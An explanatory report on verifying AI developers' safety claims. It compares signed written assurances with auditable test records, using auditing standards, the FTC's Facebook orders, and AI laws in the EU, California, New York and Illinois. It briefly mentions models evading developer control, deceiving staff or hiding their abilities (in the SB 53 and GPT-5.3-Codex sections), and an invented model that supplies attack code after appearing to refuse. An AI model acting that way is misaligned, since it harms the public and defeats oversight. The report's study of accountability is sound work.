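# Auditable Records and Written Assurances in Checking AI Developers' Safety Claims

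## Claims, written assurances and auditable records

Companies that develop artificial intelligence (AI) tell regulators, customers and the public that they tested a model before release, that its safeguards work, or that they followed their own safety rules. To verify such a statement, a regulator or auditor needs something to check it against. Some companies provide a signed letter, while others provide the test data.

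An invented claim makes the difference concrete: "Under its deployed safeguards, model M complies with fewer than 1 in 1,000 requests for help with cyberattacks." The safeguards are whatever the developer uses to prevent misuse, for instance training that teaches M to refuse and filters that block dangerous requests and answers. M "complies" when it gives the help. Suppose a regulator asks the developer to support the claim and receives this reply:

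> To the best of our knowledge and belief, model M under its deployed safeguards complies with fewer than 1 in 1,000 requests for help with cyberattacks. Our safety team tested the model extensively before release.
>
> Chief Safety Officer, 4 May 2026

The reply is a written assurance. The regulator learns from it who vouched for the figure and when, but not which requests the team tried or what the team counted as compliance. The regulator also can't tell how many requests there were, since "extensively" could mean 200 or 2 million.

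Now suppose the developer sends a folder instead. It identifies the version of M and the filters running during the test. It also contains the 10,000 requests, a note on how the team chose them, M's complete answers, the rule for judging answers, the verdict on each one, and the names and dates. The summary sheet lists 6 cases of compliance, or 0.6 in 1,000. An engineer at the regulator can check that count. She can also reread the answers the team marked as refusals, which she could not do with the letter, however honest its author was. She might find four in which M began by declining and then supplied working attack code. That would raise the count to 10 in 10,000, or exactly 1 in 1,000, so the test would no longer support the developer's claim of fewer than 1 in 1,000.

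### Terms

A *claim* is a statement that something is so. It is a *compliance claim* when a developer makes it to show that it meets a legal duty or its own published safety rules. A *written assurance* is a signed or published statement that something is so, offered without the material needed to check it. An *auditable record* is a dated, attributable and retained document or data file from which an outsider can check a claim. "Attributable" means that the outsider can tell who made it, and "retained" that somebody still has it. An *audit* is an examination in which an independent party compares claims with evidence and reports a conclusion. (Auditors also speak of "limited" and "reasonable" assurance, by which they mean how much confidence their own conclusion deserves. That is a different use of the word.)

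*Evidence* is the widest of these terms. The UK Financial Reporting Council (FRC) edition of International Standard on Auditing 580 defines audit evidence as the information an auditor uses to reach the conclusions behind an opinion, and counts management's written statements as evidence. The chief safety officer's letter is therefore evidence about M, but it is weak because everything in it depends on her knowledge and candour.

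Length and format do not determine whether a document is an assurance or a record. A 200-page report that gives only conclusions is still a written assurance, and a plain data file with 10,000 rows may be all the record a checker needs.

### The documents in which AI developers make their claims

A *frontier model* is one of the most capable general-purpose AI models of its time. Each law sets its own threshold. *Frontier AI Auditing* (Brundage, Dreksler and colleagues, 2026) includes any general-purpose model or system whose performance is at most a year behind the best.

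A *safety framework* is a developer's published set of rules for assessing and limiting severe risks from its models. M's developer might have written in its framework that it will release a model with dangerous hacking skills only if safeguards keep compliance below 1 in 1,000. The sentence about M would then be a compliance claim, and if it were false, the developer would have broken its own rule.

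A *safety evaluation* is a test of what a model can do or tends to do, run to judge a risk. Sending M the 10,000 requests is an example. The developer would put the result in a *model report*, the document that describes a model's risks, tests and safeguards to a regulator. The report may summarize months of work in one line of a table.

The same result could also serve as a premise in a *safety case*, a structured argument, supported by evidence, that a system is safe enough for a stated use. The argument for M might be that it is dangerous to others only when it complies, that it complies with fewer than 1 in 1,000 requests, and that the developer detects and bans users who try thousands of times, so the remaining risk is tolerable. Each step is a further claim, and the step about banning users needs separate evidence because the folder of 10,000 answers contains none for it.

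Outsiders seldom see what lies behind these documents. Brundage and colleagues report that most third-party assessments of frontier AI rely on public information and publicly accessible products. They write that such information rarely shows the precise conditions of a test, or whether somebody softened or withheld a bad result. Several of them work for organisations that evaluate AI models, such as METR and Apollo Research, so they have a stake in their proposed remedy, independent auditing with deep access to non-public material. Their description of what public information leaves out does not depend on that remedy, and it closely fits the letter about M.

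They also argue that publishing everything would not close the gap, because many of the details are legitimately confidential and take an expert to interpret. The folder on M, for example, contains usable attack code in its cases of compliance. An auditable record therefore need not be public, and the outsider who checks it can be a regulator or an auditor bound to secrecy.

### How financial auditors treat management's statements

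Auditors of company accounts face the same difficulty. They need statements from managers, who prepare the accounts and know things about the business that no auditor could discover alone. But an audit that consisted only of those statements would add nothing to the accounts.

In the United States, the Public Company Accounting Oversight Board (PCAOB) sets the rules for auditors of public companies. AS 2805, one of its *Auditing Standards*, requires auditors to obtain written "management representations", the auditors' term for what managers tell them. These statements are part of the evidence, but they are "not a substitute for the application of those auditing procedures" that the auditor needs as a basis for an opinion. International Standard on Auditing 580 has the same rule. Under paragraph 4 of the FRC edition, written representations are necessary, but they "do not provide sufficient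 appropriate audit evidence on their own" about any matter they deal with. The same paragraph bars the auditor from cutting back on other evidence even when management has given reliable representations.

AS 2805 contains an example of how the two kinds of evidence fit together. Auditors worry about "related parties", people or firms with ties to the company, because dealings with them can hide losses or enrich insiders. The auditor first carries out procedures to find such dealings. Even if these turn up nothing wrong, the auditor then has management state in writing that it knows of no such dealings that the company has failed to account for and disclose. For M, the equivalent would be to reread the answers first and then have the developer sign a statement that it knows of no other test with a worse result, to cover tests the checker could not look for.

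Auditors sometimes have to rely more on the written statement. If a company plans to close a line of business, the auditor may find little to corroborate the plan, so management's letter serves as evidence of what management intends. AI developers also make statements of intent, such as a promise to withdraw M if attackers find a way around its filters. The claim about M's rate of compliance is different, because anyone with access to M can test it.

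AS 2805 also covers what happens when things go wrong:

- If other evidence contradicts a representation, the auditor should investigate, and should consider whether to go on relying on what management has said about other matters.
- If management refuses to sign, the auditor cannot give a clean ("unqualified") opinion, and will ordinarily have grounds to give no opinion at all or to withdraw.
- If management signs but prevents the auditor from carrying out a procedure that the auditor considers necessary on a material matter, the auditor should qualify the opinion or decline to give one.

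The last rule matters most for AI developers because under it, a company cannot substitute a written assurance for a test. If M's developer vouched for the figure but refused access to the answers, an auditor following this rule could not report the figure as verified.

Checking a developer's claims against records does not presume bad faith. Under AS 1000, the PCAOB's standard on the auditor's general responsibilities, professional scepticism includes "not assuming that management is honest or dishonest", so the auditor asks for the same documents whether or not the company is honest.

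Auditors must in turn keep a file that lets someone else check their work. Under the PCAOB's *AS 1215*, the file must contain enough for "an experienced auditor, having no previous connection with the engagement" to understand which procedures the team carried out, when, how thoroughly and with what results, as well as what evidence it obtained and what it concluded. That auditor must also be able to determine who did the work, who reviewed it, and when. An "experienced" auditor has a reasonable understanding of auditing and has studied the company's industry. According to the standard's background notes, the Board's original proposal adapted the test from the US General Accounting Office's standard for government audits. In the same notes, the Board warned that a checklist with every step ticked and initialled still needs proper documentation behind it. The test is unchanged in the amended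 *AS 1215*, which takes effect on 15 December 2026.

AS 1215 requires an auditor who inspects a sample to identify the items. The auditor may do this by recording the source and the method of selection, for example every 40th invoice from a given journal, starting with number 452, so that someone else can pull the same invoices. The auditor must keep information that contradicts the final conclusion on any significant finding, and must document disagreements within the team about significant matters. A spoken explanation alone cannot fill a gap in the file, though it may clarify something already in writing. The auditor must complete the file within 14 days of the report's release and keep it for seven years. Once the file closes, nobody may delete anything from it, and anyone who adds to it must record the date, their name and the reason.

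AS 1215 binds auditors and covers their working papers, so it applies to a developer's own files only by analogy, but the analogy is useful. The folder on M passes if an engineer who knows how safety evaluations work, but has never dealt with the developer, can work out from the folder alone which requests the team sent to which version of M, how the team scored the answers and why the conclusion follows. It fails if she would have to ask the team what a column means or where the missing 300 answers went, even if the team has good replies.

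### The Facebook orders of 2012 and 2019

An outside examiner may also rely on what the company says, so hiring one does not by itself establish whether the company's claims are true. The US Federal Trade Commission (FTC), which acts against deceptive business practices, addressed this problem in its dealings with Facebook.

In 2012 the FTC charged Facebook with eight privacy violations, including deceptive claims about how much control consumers had over their personal data. Commissioner Christine Wilson described the settlement in a later speech as having four parts (Wilson (2019)). The first two prohibited Facebook from misrepresenting the privacy and security of consumer information and how it shared data. The third required Facebook to run a comprehensive privacy programme, and the fourth required it to have a qualified third party assess that programme. The programme had to be "reasonably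 designed" to address privacy risks and to protect the confidentiality of users' information, in wording the U.S. District Court for the District of Columbia later quoted. The outside assessments were due every two years for twenty years.

In a letter to a member of the public who wanted Facebook fined, the FTC (2012) explained that it had no authority to seek civil penalties for the original conduct, but that Facebook could face them if it violated the order.

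On 13 November 2012 Facebook (2012) sent the FTC a report that went through the order paragraph by paragraph and described "the manner and form" in which the company was complying. Edward Palmieri, its associate general counsel for privacy, signed the covering letter. On its own, the letter is a plain example of a written assurance, with a named officer, a date and a statement that the company complies. On 22 April 2013 Facebook (2013) sent the first outside assessment, which examined whether its privacy controls had been sufficient in the period from 15 August 2012. The company described the assessor as qualified, objective and independent. The public can read both letters because the Electronic Privacy Information Center, a campaign group, obtained copies under freedom of information law.

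How much such an assessment adds depends on what the assessor examines. An assessor can take management's statement that the controls work, read the policies, interview the staff responsible and conclude that the statement is fair. The regulator is then still relying on the company's account, with the assessor's endorsement. Alternatively, the assessor can draw a sample of cases and check in the company's systems whether each control worked.

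On 24 July 2019 the US government, acting on a referral from the FTC, filed a complaint that Facebook had broken the 2012 order. According to the FTC's *Order Modifying Prior Decision and Order*, the complaint alleged that Facebook had misrepresented how far users could control the privacy of their data, misrepresented what information it made accessible to third parties, and failed to establish, implement and maintain an adequate privacy programme. The outside assessors were there to examine that same programme. Under the FTC's *Stipulated Order for Civil Penalty, Monetary Judgment, and Injunctive Relief* (2019), Facebook accepted a civil penalty of $5 billion without admitting or denying the allegations. The court approved the settlement in April 2020.

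The new order changed the assessor's job. According to an FTC press release (2019), the assessor must independently gather facts, draw samples and run tests, and the assessment "must not rely primarily on assertions or attestations by Facebook management". Facebook may not misrepresent anything to the assessor. In a fact sheet, the FTC added that Facebook must hand over all relevant privacy information, and that only the FTC and an independent committee of Facebook's board can approve or remove the assessor.

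Under the fact sheet's looser version of the rule on reliance, the assessor must "look under the hood" and may not rely *solely* on what management says. An assessor who took nine-tenths of the evidence from management would satisfy that rule but would violate a ban on relying *primarily* on management's word. Both versions allow management's statements as one part of the evidence, which is also their role under AS 2805.

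The clause suggests that the Commission saw reliance on management as a weakness in the earlier arrangement. It does not prove that the 2013 assessor took Facebook's word, or that a more thorough assessment would have uncovered what the complaint later alleged.

The 2019 order also prohibits Facebook from misrepresenting the steps it "takes or has taken to verify" the privacy or security protections that third parties provide, so a false statement about checking is itself a violation. The counterpart for an AI developer would be a rule that punished a false claim that "our safety team tested the model extensively", regardless of M's true rate of compliance. The docket of the FTC (2025) shows that proceedings over a further modification of Facebook's order were still under way in January 2025.

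### What written assurances are good for

In 2019 the FTC asked Facebook for more assurances. Mark Zuckerberg and the company's designated compliance officers must each certify every quarter that Facebook is complying with its privacy programme, and every year that it is complying with the FTC's order as a whole. The FTC majority explained in its statement (FTC, 2019) that the certifications make individuals accountable, and that a false one would expose the signatory to personal liability, including civil and criminal penalties. AI laws differ in how they punish false statements, but a signature makes it easier to establish who made one.

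Under AS 2805, the letter should come from the people with overall responsibility who the auditor believes know about its contents, normally the chief executive and the chief financial officer. The auditor may also want statements from people further down, such as the person who keeps the minutes of board meetings. For M, the chief executive could likewise sign, along with the engineer who ran the tests and knows whether the folder holds all of them.

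Asking for a signature can also improve the answer. According to slides on the ICAI's *SA 580*, the Indian version of the international standard, management often considers a matter more rigorously when asked for a written statement rather than an oral one. If management then changes the wording or declines to sign, the auditor has a warning that something may be wrong. If a chief safety officer will sign "fewer than 1 in 1,000 in our March test" but not "under its deployed safeguards", the regulator knows to check the deployed safeguards, perhaps a filter that the company changed in April.

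Assurances also take little time and effort. A developer can write the letter about M in a day, while collecting, cleaning and securely sharing 10,000 answers takes far longer and uses the regulator's time as well. No regulator can retest every sentence in every model report, so it makes sense to accept a signed statement on minor points and use the engineers' time where an error would do serious harm.

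A signature is a stronger deterrent when a false statement is more likely to be discovered. The chief safety officer wrote "to the best of our knowledge and belief", a phrase that also appears in the sample letter in AS 2805. If nobody told her about the four answers in which M refused and then supplied the code, she signed in good faith, but the figure was still wrong. If somebody did, the regulator will need those answers to show that the figure was false, and a dated message or meeting note to show that she knew.

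## Records that AI laws require developers to keep and publish

The developer of a model such as M may have to comply with several laws at once. The EU AI Act has covered general-purpose models since August 2025, and California's SB 53 has covered frontier models since January 2026. New York's RAISE Act and Illinois's Artificial Intelligence Safety Measures Act take effect on 1 January 2027, although Illinois will not require annual audits until 2028. Six companies have also signed the White House Accord on Super Intelligence, a voluntary agreement of September 2026.

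The state laws mainly require developers to publish summaries. The EU rules call for fuller documentation, most of which only regulators see. None of these laws explicitly requires frontier model developers to keep every answer a model gives in a safety evaluation.

| | What the developer must write | Who sees it | How long the developer keeps it | Outside check | Maximum cost of a false statement |
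|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| EU AI Act (models with systemic risk) | Technical documentation with evaluation results; under the Code of Practice, also a framework and model reports | The EU's AI Office; the public may get summaries | 10 years after release, under the Code | Independent evaluators under the Code, with exceptions | €15 million or 3% of worldwide turnover, whichever is higher, for misleading replies to the Commission |
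| California SB 53 | Framework, transparency reports, summaries of risks from internal use | The public; a state office for the summaries on internal use | 5 years, for text it redacts | None | $1 million per violation |
| New York RAISE Act | Much the same as in California | The public; a state office for the summaries on internal use | 5 years, for text it redacts | None | $1 million, then $3 million for each later violation |
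| Illinois Act | Much the same as in California, plus an audit report written by the auditor | The public and two state bodies, with redactions | 5 years for redacted text; deployment plus 5 years for the audit report | Annual independent audit from 2028 | $1 million, then $3 million for each later violation |
| White House Accord | Reports on the company's controls | A committee of the company's board | No period set | An external auditor or evaluator | None in the Accord itself |

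### The EU AI Act

The EU AI Act, Regulation (EU) 2024/1689, has one set of rules for general-purpose models and another for "high-risk" systems, such as software that sorts job applications.

Article 53 of the EU AI Act requires the developer of a general-purpose model to draw up technical documentation and keep it up to date. Annex XI lists the minimum contents, which include the model's architecture and number of parameters, the training methods and main design choices, the data, and the computing power and energy used in training. The developer must give this documentation on request to national authorities or to the AI Office, the part of the European Commission that supervises general-purpose models. The developer must also provide separate information to companies that build products on the model and publish a summary of the training data.

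The Act adds duties for models with "systemic risk", meaning those capable enough to cause harm on a large scale. It presumes that a model has systemic risk if its training took more than 10^25 computing operations. Article 55 requires the developer to evaluate such a model with state-of-the-art methods, to carry out and document adversarial testing (in which testers attack the model to find its weaknesses), and to report serious incidents. The technical documentation must also describe the evaluation strategies in detail, including criteria, metrics and results.

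For M, this means the developer would have to describe how its team measured compliance with harmful requests and what it found. But the developer could argue that a detailed description satisfied Annex XI even if it had not kept the test data, including the 10,000 answers. The AI Office would then have to use its separate powers to demand information or test the model itself.

The Code of Practice, which the Commission published in July 2025, goes further. Signing is voluntary and is one way to demonstrate compliance with the Act (Stelling, Murray and colleagues, 2025, *Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks*). Under the Code's safety and security chapter, a signatory gives the AI Office an unredacted copy of its safety framework and, before releasing a model with systemic risk, a model report. The report must include at least five random samples of inputs and outputs from each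 relevant evaluation, and the AI Office may ask for more.

Five samples can show a reader what the requests looked like and how the team judged the answers, but they would rarely expose a miscount. If M's developer had wrongly marked 4 of the 10,000 answers as refusals, a random sample of five would have about a 1 in 500 chance of including one of them. The right to ask for more samples is therefore the more valuable part of the rule, and it also gives signatories a reason to keep the full set.

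The Code also calls for independent external evaluators to test the model alongside the developer's own staff. A signatory may do without them if its model is at least as safe as a similar one that has already been through the process, or if the signatory searched for qualified evaluators and found none. Signatories must keep their documentation, including detailed descriptions of evaluations and safeguards, for at least ten years after the model's release. They publish summaries of the framework and model reports only as far as necessary to assess or reduce systemic risk.

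Under Article 101 of the Act, a developer that gives the Commission an incorrect, incomplete or misleading reply to a formal request risks a fine of up to 3% of its worldwide annual turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher. A company with a turnover of €20 billion could be fined up to €600 million. Breaching the documentation duties themselves carries the same maximum.

The rules on test records are stricter for high-risk systems. Article 11 and Annex IV require the developer to prepare technical documentation before the system goes on the market, including "test logs and all test reports dated and signed by the responsible persons". Article 18 requires the developer to keep this documentation for ten years. Article 12 requires the system to log events automatically while it runs, so that somebody can later trace what it did. These duties don't apply yet because an amending law of July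 2026, the Digital Omnibus on AI, postponed them to 2 December 2027 for sensitive uses such as hiring, and to 2 August 2028 for AI in products that already have their own safety rules. Once they apply, the developer of a hiring tool will have a more explicit duty to keep test logs than the developer of a frontier model.

### California's SB 53

The California Legislature's *SB 53* (2025), formally the Transparency in Frontier Artificial Intelligence Act, covers models trained with more than 10^26 computing operations. It places heavier duties on "large frontier developers", whose annual revenue, including that of affiliates, is above $500 million.

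A large developer must write, implement, comply with and publish a safety framework. The framework must describe the company's approach to ten subjects, including the thresholds at which a model's abilities become dangerous, the safeguards that follow, the security of unreleased models and the risks from using models inside the company. The company must review the framework every year and, within 30 days of making a material change, publish the new version with a justification.

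When the company releases a new or substantially modified model, it must publish a transparency report. The report summarizes the company's assessments of catastrophic risk, their results, the extent to which outside evaluators took part, and what else the company did to follow its framework. Every three months, or on another reasonable schedule it sets, the company also sends the state's Office of Emergency Services a summary of any assessment of catastrophic risk from its internal use of models. The public cannot obtain those summaries under California's public-records law.

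The Act thus requires developers to give outsiders summaries, but not to keep the underlying records. Its one retention rule concerns redactions. A developer may redact its published documents to protect trade secrets, cybersecurity, public safety or national security, or to comply with other laws. It must then describe and justify the redaction as far as those concerns allow, and keep the unredacted information for five years. M's 10,000 answers would fall outside that rule if the developer never put them in a document for publication. SB 53 also requires the framework to describe the company's approach to using third parties, but does not require the company to have any outside check.

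The Act contains two bans on false statements. No frontier developer may make a "materially false or misleading" statement about catastrophic risk from its models or how it manages that risk. A large developer also may not make such a statement about whether it has implemented or complied with its framework. Both bans exempt statements made in good faith that were reasonable under the circumstances. Only the Attorney General can sue, and the civil penalty of up to $1 million per violation applies only to large developers. They face the same penalty if they fail to publish a required document, fail to report a serious incident or break their own framework.

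It is less clear than one might expect that these bans would cover a false claim about M. For the purposes of SB 53, a catastrophic risk is one of more than 50 deaths or serious injuries, or more than $1 billion in damage, from a single incident in which a model does one of three things:

- it gives expert-level help with a chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapon;
- it commits a cyberattack, or an act that would be murder, assault, extortion or theft if a human did it, without meaningful human oversight;
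- it evades the control of its developer or user.

The list does not include helping a human hacker write attack code, so a false figure for M's refusals might not count as a statement about catastrophic risk. It would be easier to challenge as a false statement about the framework, since M's developer wrote the limit of 1 in 1,000 into its own rules. Even then, the developer's lawyers could argue that a rule about human hackers is not part of the framework, because the Act defines a framework as a set of protocols for catastrophic risk.

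#### The allegation about GPT-5.3-Codex

In February 2026 the Midas Project, a watchdog group, alleged that OpenAI had broken SB 53 when it released GPT-5.3-Codex, a coding model. OpenAI had treated the model as "High" for cybersecurity under its safety framework, the Preparedness Framework. According to the Midas Project, that rating required safeguards against misbehaviour by the model itself, such as deceiving staff or hiding its abilities, and OpenAI released the model without them.

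OpenAI disputed this and told *Fortune* it was confident it complied with the law. It read the framework as requiring those safeguards only when a model combines high cyber ability with the ability to act on its own over long periods, which it said GPT-5.3-Codex had not shown. The company acknowledged that the framework's wording was ambiguous and said it would clarify it.

In this dispute, an outsider could use the evaluation logs to examine whether the model lacked long-range autonomy, but not to establish whether OpenAI's framework required the safeguards regardless of autonomy. The second question depends on what the framework's text means, and SB 53 gives developers wide freedom in how they write their frameworks.

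### How specific developers' frameworks are

Stelling and colleagues at SaferAI, an organisation that rates how AI companies manage risk, studied the frameworks of twelve AI developers in December 2025, shortly before SB 53 took effect. They scored each framework against 65 weighted criteria covering how the company identifies, analyses and reduces risks, and who oversees the process. The criteria adapt practices from industries such as aviation and nuclear power. The team published all 780 scores with supporting quotations and reasons, so a company that disagrees with a score can see how the team arrived at it.

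Anthropic scored highest, at 34%, and Cohere lowest, at 8%. The median was 18%. Stelling and colleagues calculated that a company would score 54% if it adopted the best practice found among the twelve on every criterion. So the criteria include a good deal that no company has promised, but a typical company could triple its score by copying its competitors.

Vague wording is the main obstacle to enforcing a framework. All twelve developers scored below 25% on defining how much risk they would tolerate, and their thresholds often depend on words such as "severe" or "acceptable" without any measurable condition. Most use phrases like "may consider" or "as appropriate" about major steps such as pausing development. M's invented framework is easier to enforce because it contains a number. If its developer had promised only to keep misuse "at an acceptable level", an engineer could reread all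 10,000 answers and still not know whether the company had kept its promise.

The frameworks also contain little about who checks the company's work. Seven of the twelve scored 0% on involving internal auditors, the employees who examine a company's own controls. The median score for having a dedicated executive risk officer was also 0%. Anthropic, at 75%, was the only company to document a similar position in detail. Stelling and colleagues suggest that current frameworks may be better at helping a company learn than at helping outsiders hold it accountable.

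The scores measure what companies promise in writing. The study did not establish whether companies do more or less than their frameworks commit them to, and it assessed whether commitments were present, not how good they were. The benchmark comes from an earlier paper by a team led by Siméon Campos, who also co-wrote this study, and a different benchmark could change the ranking. Stelling and colleagues say that low scores may be natural in such a young field, and that flexible wording may be a practical response to technical uncertainty.

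SB 53 also gives companies a self-interested reason to be vague. A company can be fined for missing a target of "fewer than 1 in 1,000", but faces much less risk of a fine if it writes "acceptable" instead. Stelling and colleagues note that what counts as violating a framework is still legally unclear. They also found that some companies had weakened commitments in later versions without a clear justification. SB 53 now requires companies to publish a justification for any material change, but sets no standard for how good it must be.

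### New York's abandoned duty to keep replicable test records

The New York State Senate's *Responsible AI Safety and Education (RAISE) Act* (2025), as the legislature originally passed it, required large developers to record the specific tests they used to assess a frontier model, and the results, in "sufficient detail for third parties to replicate the testing procedure". Developers had to do this before deployment, "as and when reasonably possible", and keep the information for as long as the model was deployed plus five years.

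For M, such a record would have to identify the requests, the model version, the filters and the rule for judging answers, so that another team could repeat the test. The developer might not have had to keep all 10,000 original answers, because a team can repeat a procedure without them. The text also did not specify who could see the record. It gave the Attorney General and the state's homeland security division access to the developer's safety protocol but had no matching provision for the test results. Even so, its requirements for test records would have been stricter than those in SB 53.

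New York later repealed the duty to keep replicable test records and did not replace it. According to the law firm Wiley's *New York Finalizes RAISE Act for Frontier AI Models* (2026), Governor Kathy Hochul signed the original text on 19 December 2025 after negotiating a follow-up bill with lawmakers, and signed that bill on 27 March 2026. The follow-up, in the New York State Senate's amended *Responsible AI Safety and Education (RAISE) Act*, replaced the whole article with one that mostly repeats SB 53 word for word. As in California, the only records a developer must keep are the unredacted versions of what it redacts, for five years. The new article takes effect on 1 January 2027, according to the New York State Senate's online edition of the statute (2026).

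The original text was to take effect 90 days after it became law, about a week before the governor signed the replacement. The duty to keep replicable records may therefore have been in force for a few days in March 2026, though developers would have had little time to comply.

The amendment also cut the maximum penalty from $10 million to $1 million for a first violation and from $30 million to $3 million for later ones. But it widened the rule on false statements in one respect. The 2025 text prohibited a developer from knowingly making false or materially misleading statements or omissions about the documents it had to produce. The amendment removed the knowledge requirement and instead exempted statements that were both reasonable and made in good faith.

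Suppose nobody at M's developer knew that the team had misjudged four answers. Under the original wording, the developer would not have made a knowingly false statement by publishing the figure. Under the new wording, if the law covers the claim, the Attorney General could argue that it was unreasonable to publish a figure so close to the limit without having a second person recheck the refusals. The developer could then use its records in its defence to show what checks it had made.

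New York also created an office within its Department of Financial Services to administer the Act. As in California, developers send it periodic summaries of risks from internal use. They must also file a statement of their owners and contact persons, and the office may charge $1,000 for each day that a developer leaves false information in that statement uncorrected. The office can also make rules, and may consider "additional reporting or publication requirements" that would help safety and transparency. It could perhaps use this power to require more detail about tests. It is unclear whether it could also restore a duty to *keep* replicable records, because the clause covers reporting and publication but not retention.

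Lawmakers also dropped the third-party audit that earlier drafts of the Act had included (MultiState, *New York Finalizes AI Safety Law After Last-Minute Negotiations*, 2026).

### Annual audits in Illinois

Illinois adopted the audit requirement that New York had dropped. Governor JB Pritzker signed the law on 6 July 2026, despite the Trump administration's strong opposition to state regulation of AI developers, according to the law firm Skadden's *Illinois Enacts AI Safety Law* (2026). *Illinois SB 315 signals next phase of AI regulation* (2026), from the law firm Cooley, identifies the audit requirement as what sets Illinois apart from California and New York.

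The Illinois General Assembly's *Artificial Intelligence Safety Measures Act* has much the same provisions as SB 53 on frameworks, transparency reports, redactions and false statements. Unlike SB 53, it also requires large developers to provide the summaries in their transparency reports in a machine-readable format, "to facilitate verification of model claims". This would make it easier to compare figures across companies, but they would still be providing only summaries.

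A large developer must hire a third party every year to audit its compliance with these duties, starting on 1 January 2028 or 90 days after it first qualifies as large, whichever is later. One of the duties is to comply with its own framework, so an auditor of M's developer would have reason to examine the limit of 1 in 1,000. The auditor must be competent in frontier model safety, neither side may have a financial interest in the other, and the developer may not make payment depend on the result. The developer chooses the auditor, and the Act does not require the state to approve the choice. Facebook, by contrast, needs the FTC's approval for the assessor of its privacy programme.

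The auditor is entitled to "all materials reasonably necessary" for the audit, including unredacted versions of what the developer has published. This is the strongest access right in any of the state laws. For M, it should cover the folder of answers if the developer has kept it. The Act does not require the developer to keep it, so an auditor who arrives a year after the test may find only the summary sheet.

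The developer may also impose security rules on the auditor. It can require the auditor to read material on its premises, and it can restrict taking notes and copying or removing documents. Such limits make sense for a folder that contains working attack code, but they may make it hard for an auditor to keep the kind of file that the PCAOB requires in AS 1215, which lets an experienced outsider see what evidence the team examined. The Act calls for audits "consistent with generally accepted auditing standards and best practices" but names no particular standard, so auditors and developers will have to work out how to reconcile the security rules with the need for audit records.

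The auditor's report must contain:

- a description of whether the developer has "substantially complied", with any material deviations, the reasons for them and recommendations;
- a detailed assessment of the developer's internal controls, including whether senior staff have the authority to make the rules work;
- the audit's methodology and the nature of the information the auditor reviewed;
- the names of the people who took part, any conflicts of interest they have and how the auditor manages them;
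- the lead auditor's signature, certifying the results.

A reader can use the methodology to judge how far to trust the conclusion. An auditor who interviewed the safety team and one who reread a sample of M's answers might both report substantial compliance, but they would have to describe different work. The Act has no clause like the one in Facebook's 2019 order against relying primarily on management's word. The Act's reference to generally accepted standards may have a similar effect, because financial auditors cannot substitute management's statements for their own procedures.

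Within 30 days of receiving the auditor's report, the developer must publish a high-level summary and a redacted copy, and send the redacted copy to the Attorney General and the Illinois Emergency Management Agency. Both can ask for access to the report, but the Act lets the developer make the usual redactions to what they see. The developer must keep the full report for as long as it deploys a frontier model, plus five years. The Act doesn't set a retention period for the test data or the auditor's notes.

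A large developer that skips the audit faces the same civil penalties as one that makes a false statement, up to $1 million for the first violation and $3 million for each later one. An unfavourable report carries no penalty in itself, but it may give the Attorney General evidence that the developer broke its framework.

#### Two California bills

California lawmakers have also proposed bills on outside checks of AI. SB 813, as introduced in 2025, would let the state designate private organisations to certify AI models, and would give developers that obtain a certificate some protection in lawsuits over harm. AB 1405 would create a state register of AI auditors and a way to report their misconduct. In their 2025 versions, neither bill would require frontier developers to commission audits.

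### The White House Accord

On 29 September 2026 President Trump and the leaders of Anthropic, Google, Meta, Nvidia, OpenAI and xAI signed the White House Accord on Super Intelligence. Crowell & Moring's *White House Announces AI Responsibility Accord* (2026) reports that the accord fits on a single page and that the president called the approach corporate "self-policing". Mascellino's *Trump, Six AI Giants Sign 'Super Intelligence' Safety Accord* (2026) describes it as voluntary.

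The Accord has four layers, which The Western Journal's *White House Releases 4-Point AI Accord Signed by Trump and Industry Leaders* (2026) quotes at length. Each company will monitor its models during training and deployment for dangers such as cyberattacks and biological threats, and an internal team will check that its controls work. The company will also work with "an independent external auditor or evaluator" who assesses the same controls. An independent board committee will receive reports from the internal teams and outside auditors, and make sure the company fixes any problems.

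As written, the third layer goes further than California or New York law, neither of which requires an outside check. But Business Standard's *US AI accord* notes that the Accord does not establish a common auditor or specify a testing method, and leaves the companies to agree on standards at regular meetings. A company could therefore say it had kept the commitment whether it hired a firm to reread thousands of answers or to review its policies for an afternoon.

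The reports go to the board committee. The four commitments do not require a company to publish anything, send the government a copy or keep test records, so an outsider would learn about an audit mainly from what the company chose to disclose. The signatories did accept that "it may make sense to codify these steps into laws or regulations" as the technology develops.

The Accord sets no penalty for a company that ignores it or falsely claims to follow it, but laws may apply to the false claim. A large developer that never hired an auditor would be breaking a voluntary promise. But if it announced that an auditor had approved its safeguards against biological weapons when none had, California's Attorney General could sue it under SB 53 for making a false statement about how it manages catastrophic risk.

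## How regulators refuse incomplete or vague submissions

A company that needs a licence has a strong reason to answer a regulator's questions, because it cannot build or sell anything until the regulator is satisfied. Nuclear and medical regulators use this leverage to send back applications that leave things out or are too vague to check. Their procedures differ in detail but follow much the same sequence:

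1. The regulator checks the application against a list of required items. The applicant has to supply each item or explain why it does not apply, and the regulator has to identify what is missing.
2. Specialists judge whether the content supports the applicant's conclusion. The applicant has to persuade them, so any doubt they cannot resolve counts against it.
3. If the specialists need more, they send written questions with a deadline. They have to specify what they want to know, and the applicant has to answer in substance and on time.
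4. The regulator approves or denies the application. It has to give reasons for a denial, which the applicant can usually contest, but the applicant has no permission in the meantime.

The burden of proof stays with the applicant, so a regulator can refuse to license a reactor without showing that it is dangerous. If M needed a licence, the regulator could likewise reject the chief safety officer's letter without showing that M complied with more than 1 in 1,000 harmful requests.

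### The Oklo reactor application

On 11 March 2020 Oklo, a California company, applied to the US Nuclear Regulatory Commission (NRC) for a licence to build and operate a small reactor called Aurora at the Idaho National Laboratory. The NRC rejected the application 22 months later and gave its reasons in *Denial of the Aurora Combined Operating License Application* (2022).

The NRC's staff found large gaps in Oklo's application at the first check. They would normally have declined to accept it and given Oklo up to six months to fill the gaps. Instead they accepted it and split the review into two steps. In the first, which they expected to take five months, Oklo would supply the missing information on four topics. The full technical review would follow.

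Two of the topics were never resolved. One was the "maximum credible accident", the worst accident that could realistically happen at the plant. The other was which parts of the plant are necessary for safety and so must meet stricter requirements. Oklo asserted that Aurora needed no safety-related parts to control the nuclear reaction, remove heat or contain radioactive material. This could be true of a very small reactor, but the staff could not tell how Oklo had reached that conclusion.

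The staff held public meetings in August 2020, sent written questions in September and examined Oklo's internal documents in October. Oklo replied to the questions on 30 October. The staff found that the replies helped them understand the approach but lacked the detail needed to plan a review. In December Oklo asked for a pause, and in July 2021 it submitted two general reports on its methods. The staff said these contained "conceptual information, rather than repeatable methodologies". They listed eight areas where they needed more information and met Oklo three times in September to explain. They concluded that the revised reports of October added no substantive information.

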